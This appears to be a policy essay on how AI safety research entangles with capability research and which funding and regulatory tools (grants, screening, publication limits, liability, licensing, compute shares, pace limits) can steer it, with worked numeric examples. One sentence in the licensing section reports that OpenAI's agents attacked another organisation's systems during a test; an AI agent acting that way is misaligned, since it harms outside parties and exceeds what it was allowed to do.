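- **Moral philosophy.** A system that does original moral philosophy could have few side effects if researchers build it from existing capabilities. A system for research or reflection in general would have extremely large ones.
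- **Moral decision-making.** Researchers can predict the consequences of an action with the model's existing knowledge of the world. If they improve that knowledge in order to predict consequences better, they advance a general capability.
- **Honesty.** A lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model doesn't normally use, and developers could then draw on it. Hendrycks and his co-author suggest studying how a model represents truth instead of searching for what it knows.

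Security research varies in the same way. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend using machine learning to detect threats but advise against automated penetration testing, in which a program attacks a network to find its weaknesses. A funder who ranked "AI for cyberdefence" as a single area would have to average the scores of the two.

Averages like this can mislead. Suppose two areas each have ten projects, all of which improve safety equally. In the first area, nine projects have no effect on capabilities and the tenth adds 10 units. In the second, every project adds half a unit. The second area ranks better because it adds an average of 0.5 units per project, compared with 1 in the first. But nine of the first area's projects are better than any in the second, so a funder who can recognise and avoid the tenth should choose the first area.

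Funders may not be able to recognise such a project in advance. *dual useness is a ratio*, a forum post, proposes judging each technique by how much it shortens AI timelines compared with how much it improves the chance of success. It criticises RLHF on this basis, arguing that it helped a lot with the alignment companies need to sell products, but not much with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

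The post predicts that researchers who have many ideas and readily drop the bad ones will find projects with better ratios than researchers attached to one big idea. It also predicts that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will often settle for a project just good enough to defend to their friends. If so, a funder may learn more from an applicant's record of abandoning projects than from the applicant's field.

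### Why placings change

RLHF would probably have ranked much lower for advancing capabilities in 2017, before companies used it in products. Interpretability may also be moving up the ranking now that companies use its tools in training. *request stop advancing ai capabilities*, a forum post that asks people to stop working directly on the frontier, concedes that much alignment research may be entangled with capability research and could become more so as it progresses.

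Ranking research areas by their measured effects on capabilities is problematic because early methods often work too poorly to be useful, so tests show no capability gains. By the time a method works well enough for tests to show gains, researchers have usually published it.

An area can also move down the ranking. Once every large developer has its own team working on RLHF, another safety researcher's RLHF paper probably speeds up development less than the first ones did. A funder needs to know how much the next project would add, which may be little even in an area that advanced capabilities a great deal in the past.

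### Who uses the results

A more basic objection is that no technical research is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and for what. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends can help that user build a dangerous one, and so can a truthful system that answers the user's technical questions. Interpretability tools can help a careful developer find a fault, but they can also help a reckless developer train the next model sooner. On this view, researchers should ask who will receive their results and what they are likely to do with them.

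The objection is persuasive against any fixed ranking. The same evaluation has different effects depending on whether a government keeps it private or a developer uses it for training, yet both uses fall in the same row of the table. That doesn't mean all areas are equally risky. A reckless developer has many uses for a better training method and very few for a standard on reporting incidents, so a funder can still learn something about how people could use an area's work from what the area usually produces.

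People who make the objection also tend to claim that alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies use them to ship products faster. They base this on long observation of the field rather than measurement. Exceptions would include power aversion, if it makes systems less useful, and any precaution that customers dislike.

A ranking based on capabilities would miss some uses of safety research. *when is ai safety research harmful* considers a world in which AI systems improve in sudden jumps. A household robot would be too dangerous to sell without basic safety work, and companies would make no money from weak systems. Basic safety work would make each system look safe until a jump produced a dangerous one. Somebody would then be more likely to deploy that system because of the safety work, even if the work had not made any system more capable.

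### Why the lowest-ranked area may not be the best to fund

A ranking of side effects leaves out the benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues deliberately didn't investigate. Under the level criterion, a funder has to count both benefits and side effects. Suppose a grant could fund either a reporting standard or an interpretability project. The standard would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and have no side effects. The interpretability project would lower it by 0.05 points but add 0.02 by advancing capabilities, for a net reduction of 0.03 points, three times that of the standard.

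Some research also ranks low because nobody wants to use it, in which case it doesn't make anyone safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that power aversion would make systems less valuable, especially in war, and that few militaries would accept it without international coordination. Their questionnaire checks for this problem. They count a large loss of capability or revenue for the developer as evidence that a method isn't viable without firm regulation.

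Grants in low-ranked areas are more likely to produce research that would not otherwise exist. Companies already pay for reliability research, so a foundation that funds more of it may be paying for work that would have happened anyway. Few companies have a commercial reason to develop ways for rival states to verify each other's claims about computing power. For some funders, that difference may be a better reason to choose verification than its small effect on capabilities.

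## Which policies can steer research when the two kinds of knowledge are entangled?

A funder can avoid the most entangled projects, but a government can also make companies pay for harm from AI or restrict the uses that cause it. How far it does so changes which research deserves a subsidy. A formula in Donald's model of clean and dirty technology shows why.

### Subsidies and unpriced harm

According to Donald, the reward for an innovation, including any subsidy, should equal:

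value in production now + value to later research − unpriced harm per tonne × extra emissions

The value to later research includes the benefit to everyone who builds on the innovation, in its own field or another. The unpriced harm is the part of the damage from a tonne of carbon that the carbon price doesn't cover, and the full formula sums this harm over all future years. If an innovation reduces emissions, the last term increases its reward.

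When polluters pay for all their damage, the last term disappears. A field then warrants a large subsidy only if it contributes a lot to later research compared with what it earns in the market. Clean technology does badly on this test. Donald scores each technology's long-run importance as a source of knowledge, with the scores adding up to 100. Clean transport scores 0.67 but earns 4.9 percent of income.

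He also calculates the best subsidies when politics keeps the carbon price too low. The table shows subsidies relative to the gap between private and social returns that all technologies share. Losses are relative to a full carbon price and depend on how heavily the government discounts the future.

| Carbon price | Best clean research subsidies | Carbon emissions in 2200 | Loss of consumption, 0.1% discount rate | Loss of consumption, 1.5% discount rate |
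|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost of the damage | On average 38.4% of the gap for transport and 66% for electricity over the first century | 0.27 billion tonnes | none | none |
| A tenth of the cost | Higher by about 20 to 30% of the gap | 3.08 billion tonnes | 1.49% | 0.29% |
| Zero | Similar increase at first, then a rapid rise after a century | 8.46 billion tonnes | almost 100% | 0.87% |

Subsidies work badly without a carbon price, partly because a more productive economy pushes emissions back up. Without a carbon price, a 1 percent improvement in clean technology cuts emissions by only about 0.29 percent for electricity and 0.25 percent for transport.

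The other reason is that a subsidy doesn't stop anyone from using dirty technology. Even a small carbon price eventually drives it out of production if the price keeps growing. Without a carbon price, the government has to end dirty research altogether, and losing the knowledge that research passes on slows growth.

### The same reasoning for AI

A grant for AI safety research doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model either. Suppose two projects are competing for a grant:

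- **A reporting standard** passes on knowledge worth $1 million to later researchers and prevents $5 million of harm.
- **A reliability method** passes on knowledge worth $4 million and also prevents $5 million of harm, but it encourages people to use AI more, which causes another $8 million of harm.

The table shows how much support each project deserves beyond what developers would pay for it themselves.

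| Share of harm that developers pay for | Reporting standard | Reliability method |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1 million | $4 million |
| Half | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| None | $6 million | $1 million |

If developers pay for all the harm, they already have a reason to fund research that reduces it, and they will add only uses whose value exceeds their harm. The funder can then judge projects only by the knowledge they pass on, and should prefer the reliability method. If developers pay for none of the harm, the funder has to take that harm into account, and should prefer the standard. So the less a government prices or restricts harm from AI, the more a safety subsidy should depend on the project's capability externality.

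A weak restriction on AI probably would not achieve most of the benefit of a strong one, although Donald's results might suggest that it would. A small carbon price works by encouraging buyers to switch to a clean substitute. AI customers have no such substitute, so a small charge would probably reduce their use only slightly.

### What officials have to tell apart

Entanglement is a problem for any policy that requires someone to separate safety research from capability research. The table compares policies by how much separation they require.

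| Policy | What an official has to tell apart | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for chosen areas | One research area from another | Entangled projects within a good area |
| Project screening | Harmful projects from useful ones, before anyone does the work | Side effects nobody expected |
| Limits on publication | Results that mostly help capability from results that mostly help safety | Use of the results inside the company, and investment that safer products attract |
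| Liability | Harm that an AI system caused from harm with other causes | Catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for |
| Licensing at deployment | Systems that are safe to release from systems that aren't | Harm from models before release |
| Compute reserved for safety | Safety research from capability research, unless companies must publish the results | Side effects of genuine safety research |
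| Limits on pace | Capability research from customer service, or acceptable risks from unacceptable ones | Rivals outside the limit |

### Grants and project screening

Grants for chosen research areas are the easiest of these policies to run, because an official only has to check that a project fits its area, such as verification. Grants can also support work that no company would pay for, and bring in researchers from other fields without anyone having to enforce a rule.

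The main objection to subsidizing broad categories of research is that companies can easily exploit them. Suppose a government refunds 30 percent of spending on "safety research", and a company already spends $100 million a year making its agents more reliable. The company can claim $30 million for work it would have done anyway and spend the refund on training a larger model. The government would do better to subsidize a narrow list of research areas that have little commercial value.

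Screening individual projects can catch a harmful project in a useful research area, but when most projects are useful, it can reject more useful projects than harmful ones. Suppose 5 of 100 projects do more harm than good, and a reviewer rejects 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the other 95. The reviewer rejects 4 harmful projects and 9.5 useful ones. If the money for rejected projects goes unspent, screening helps overall only if the average harmful project does at least about 2.4 times as much net harm as the average useful one does good.

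If a funder has more good applications than it can fund, wrongly rejecting one does little harm because another takes its place. Screening therefore suits an oversubscribed foundation better than a government that wants to expand a small field. It also makes more sense for a few large projects than for many small ones, because reviewers have time to look closely at each and one mistake could do a lot of damage.

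### Limits on publication

An official deciding whether to restrict publication can examine a result rather than predict it. Restrictions could also slow competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader in AI. In its calibration, that country initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This figure comes from assumptions about the size of the lead and how fast it would shrink rather than from measurements, and published research is only one way knowledge spreads.

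A secret result can still help the company that found it. If an interpretability team discovers a cheaper way to train models, its colleagues can use the method the next day. A limit on publication can therefore preserve a leading company's advantage without slowing that company.

Restrictions make the most sense for a specific result that would help many reckless developers and few safety researchers, such as detailed instructions for making agents better at attacking networks. A general rule against publishing anything that could advance capabilities would also block much alignment and interpretability research.

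### Liability and licensing

Liability and licensing apply to AI systems, not research, so officials don't need to decide whether the work behind a system was about safety or capability. A company that has to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to buy safety research and avoid risky uses. Liability is the closest of these policies to the carbon price in Donald's formula.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets releases a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could raise that amount, but no insurer could compensate people for human extinction.

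Developers may also underestimate the risk. If this company thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, it will expect to pay only $100 million. Gan cites a related finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes on AI are not enough when developers have different beliefs about the risk.

A licence avoids the problem of compensation because it requires approval before release. The regulator can refuse a system whose developer is overconfident, and can set conditions for particular uses. But someone has to judge how dangerous the system is, using tests that may miss important failures. Strict requirements could also keep out small companies.

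Licensing at deployment also comes too late for some risks, because a model can do damage before anyone applies to release it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another organisation's systems during a test in July 2026. Rules for training and internal use would have to cover those risks.

### Reserving compute for safety

A government could instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. According to Gan, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

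AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a policy that would limit how AI companies use their compute. In its example, companies would use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including training more capable models. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split.

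AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety from capability research, because companies know more about the work and most research will probably involve both. It proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

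This rule removes much of the incentive to cheat, but if an honest safety project finds a better way to train models as a side effect, every developer gets it. Publication could also make the research less useful, because a company may avoid testing its best models or methods if doing so would reveal them to competitors. AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

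The proposal would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules and raise the minimum once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. In another option, which AI Futures Project considers competitive, the results stay private and auditors estimate how much any capability findings would benefit the company. This would protect secrets but require the difficult judgement that publication is meant to avoid.

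The side effects of safety research on capabilities matter more when capability research is strictly limited. AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the 25 percent of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research. Only 5 percent is left for capability research itself, so the side effects would double the compute effectively devoted to it. If doubling that compute makes research about 41 percent faster, as in Gan's model, a substantial part of the remaining capability progress would come from safety research.

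Current records are probably too rough to enforce such a rule. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety takes about 6 percent of its research compute, but that estimate is based on best-effort labels for a single week. If a sixth of the work labelled as safety was capability research, the true share would be 5 percent. The estimate also leaves out compute used to serve customers. If research takes 70 percent of a company's compute, 6 percent of that is about 4 percent of the total, which is below the proposed starting minimum.

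### Who should give up the compute?

More compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan compares these two sources in a model of an AI company that initially allocates 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The model's risk figures all depend on his hazard equation and the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

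In the baseline, the regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during takeoff, or about two months of average service. If customers give up the compute and safety gets a constant share, that share rises to 14.8 percent and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57.7 percent.

Giving safety research more compute early reduces the risk to about 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Safety research starts with over a third of all compute, and its share falls back to 5 percent halfway through capability development. This helps because early safety knowledge protects people for longer, and early compute is worth less to customers while models are still weak. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to about 14 percent.

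Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time, but it delays better models for customers. In Gan's baseline, the compute should therefore come from customers' share if they can immediately use the compute freed when capability research ends. It should come from capability research instead if that research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay.

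Anthropic may already be above that level. Its accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64 percent. The answer also depends on how much customers value extra compute, which Gan assumed rather than estimated.

### Choosing before anyone knows the side effects

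A regulator may have to fix the shares before finding out how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 sets of assumptions about safety research to see how serious a mistake could be. The sets differ in how productive the research is, how well early findings apply to stronger models, whether extra compute makes the research more productive, whether danger continues after the takeoff period, and whether the research advances capabilities.

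Three of the cases include the side effect of one fifth that Gan used in his other simulation:

effective capability compute = capability compute + 0.2 × safety compute

Gan considers fixed splits that satisfy the limits on lost service and delay in all 13 cases. Gan compares each split's risk in every case with the risk under the best split for that case, then chooses the split with the smallest worst-case difference. At the baseline budget, the chosen split gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers if customers immediately receive all the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end. The table gives some of the results.

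| Assumption about safety research | Risk with the fixed split | Excess risk from not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.05% | 0 points |
| A quarter as productive | 96.75% | 0 points |
| More productive as total compute grows | 35.23% | 0 points |
| Advances capabilities | 58.68% | 5.44 points |
| More productive as total compute grows, and advances capabilities | 36.18% | 5.90 points |
| Less productive, less useful for stronger models, and advances capabilities | 98.06% | 0.24 points |

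In the ten cases without side effects, the excess risk at this budget is at most 0.15 percentage points, even if customers can't use the freed compute. The best split hardly depends on how productive safety research is. With side effects, the excess risk reaches 5.90 percentage points in the worst case.

The 5.90 points are mainly a missed opportunity to do more safety research. If the split stays the same, the side effects raise the risk by only about one point in that case, from 35.23 to 36.18 percent.

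Gan's formula shows where the opportunity comes from. If safety work helps capability research, the company can move some compute from capability to safety without slowing down. It could use 47.6 percent for capability and 16.9 percent for safety, and capability would still advance at its original pace:

47.6 + 0.2 × 16.9 = 51 = 50 + 0.2 × 5

Customers would still get 35.5 percent. A regulator who wasn't sure the side effects would occur couldn't safely make this change, because without them progress would be delayed and customers would lose more than the budget allows.

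So within Gan's model, learning whether safety research advances capabilities is more useful than learning whether its productivity is weak, because the first would remove the 5.90 points of worst-case excess risk and the second would leave it unchanged. Entanglement is also a reason to move compute from capability research to safety research rather than to do less safety research.

These conclusions depend on how Gan assumed danger rises with capability, on his fixing the side effect at 0.2, and on his comparing only constant splits spaced half a point apart. When he varied other parts of the model, the excess risk rose to as much as 1.13 points without side effects and to between 7.2 and 10.7 points with them. A small excess also doesn't mean that the policy is safe. If danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period, the fixed split leaves a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe,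 even though no other split he compared does better.

### Limits on the pace of development

A limit on capability progress can offset the side effects of safety research without anyone having to identify them in each project. If safety work makes models more capable than expected, the regulator can tighten the limit. AI Futures Project discusses three main ways to slow development, in addition to the compute minimums.

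A pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This rule would be simple to check, but it would leave no compute for safety research. Exempting safety research would bring back the problem of separating it from capability work. During the pause, people could also keep making existing models more efficient, and companies could prepare training data to use afterwards.

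One policy would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help develop new ones. This would have the largest effect if AI research were speeding up quickly. Auditors would have to recognise when employees were using AI for research, and an exception for safety research would again require them to separate it from capability research.

Under a **risk ceiling**, independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes a catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance at, for example, about 1 percent a month. A company could continue if its safety research offset the risk from its capability gains, so the ceiling applies the level criterion directly. It would also reward companies for choosing safer but more expensive methods.

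AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its proposals, but also one of the hardest to implement. Assessors would have to quantify the risk of events that have never happened, and companies would press them for lower estimates. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to everyone. A monthly ceiling might also give companies little reason to fund safety research whose benefits come years later.

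Cutting research compute may slow progress less than people expect. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute for capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22. The delay is short because total compute keeps growing and research speed depends on the square root of compute. A regulator who wants a long delay would need a much deeper cut or a direct limit on capability.

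The best time to slow down depends partly on what rivals do. AI Futures Project wants to save most of the delay for the late stages, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. It objects to fixed compute shares because most of the delay they create comes earlier. Gan finds that late delays can raise global risk if a rival country keeps racing, because the rival catches up when both countries have very capable systems. In his calibration, a risk ceiling or a rule requiring older models for research has this effect, even though it lowers the leading country's own risk. Compute minimums spread the delay more evenly.

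AI Futures Project still supports limits even if only the United States adopts them. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much Chinese progress builds on American models and methods. China might introduce similar limits, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. Slower American progress would also leave less for Chinese companies to copy or steal. But the requirement to publish safety research could work against this by giving Chinese companies any capability findings in that research.

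An agreement between the two countries would reduce that risk, but Gan argues that it would become harder to maintain over time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In one example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

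Matching commitments to safety research extend it to about 26 months, because they make cooperation more valuable to both countries. But inspectors would need to verify those commitments, and a country could gain capability from entangled research while appearing to comply. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international pause would make research transparent, so neither country could easily keep such gains to itself.
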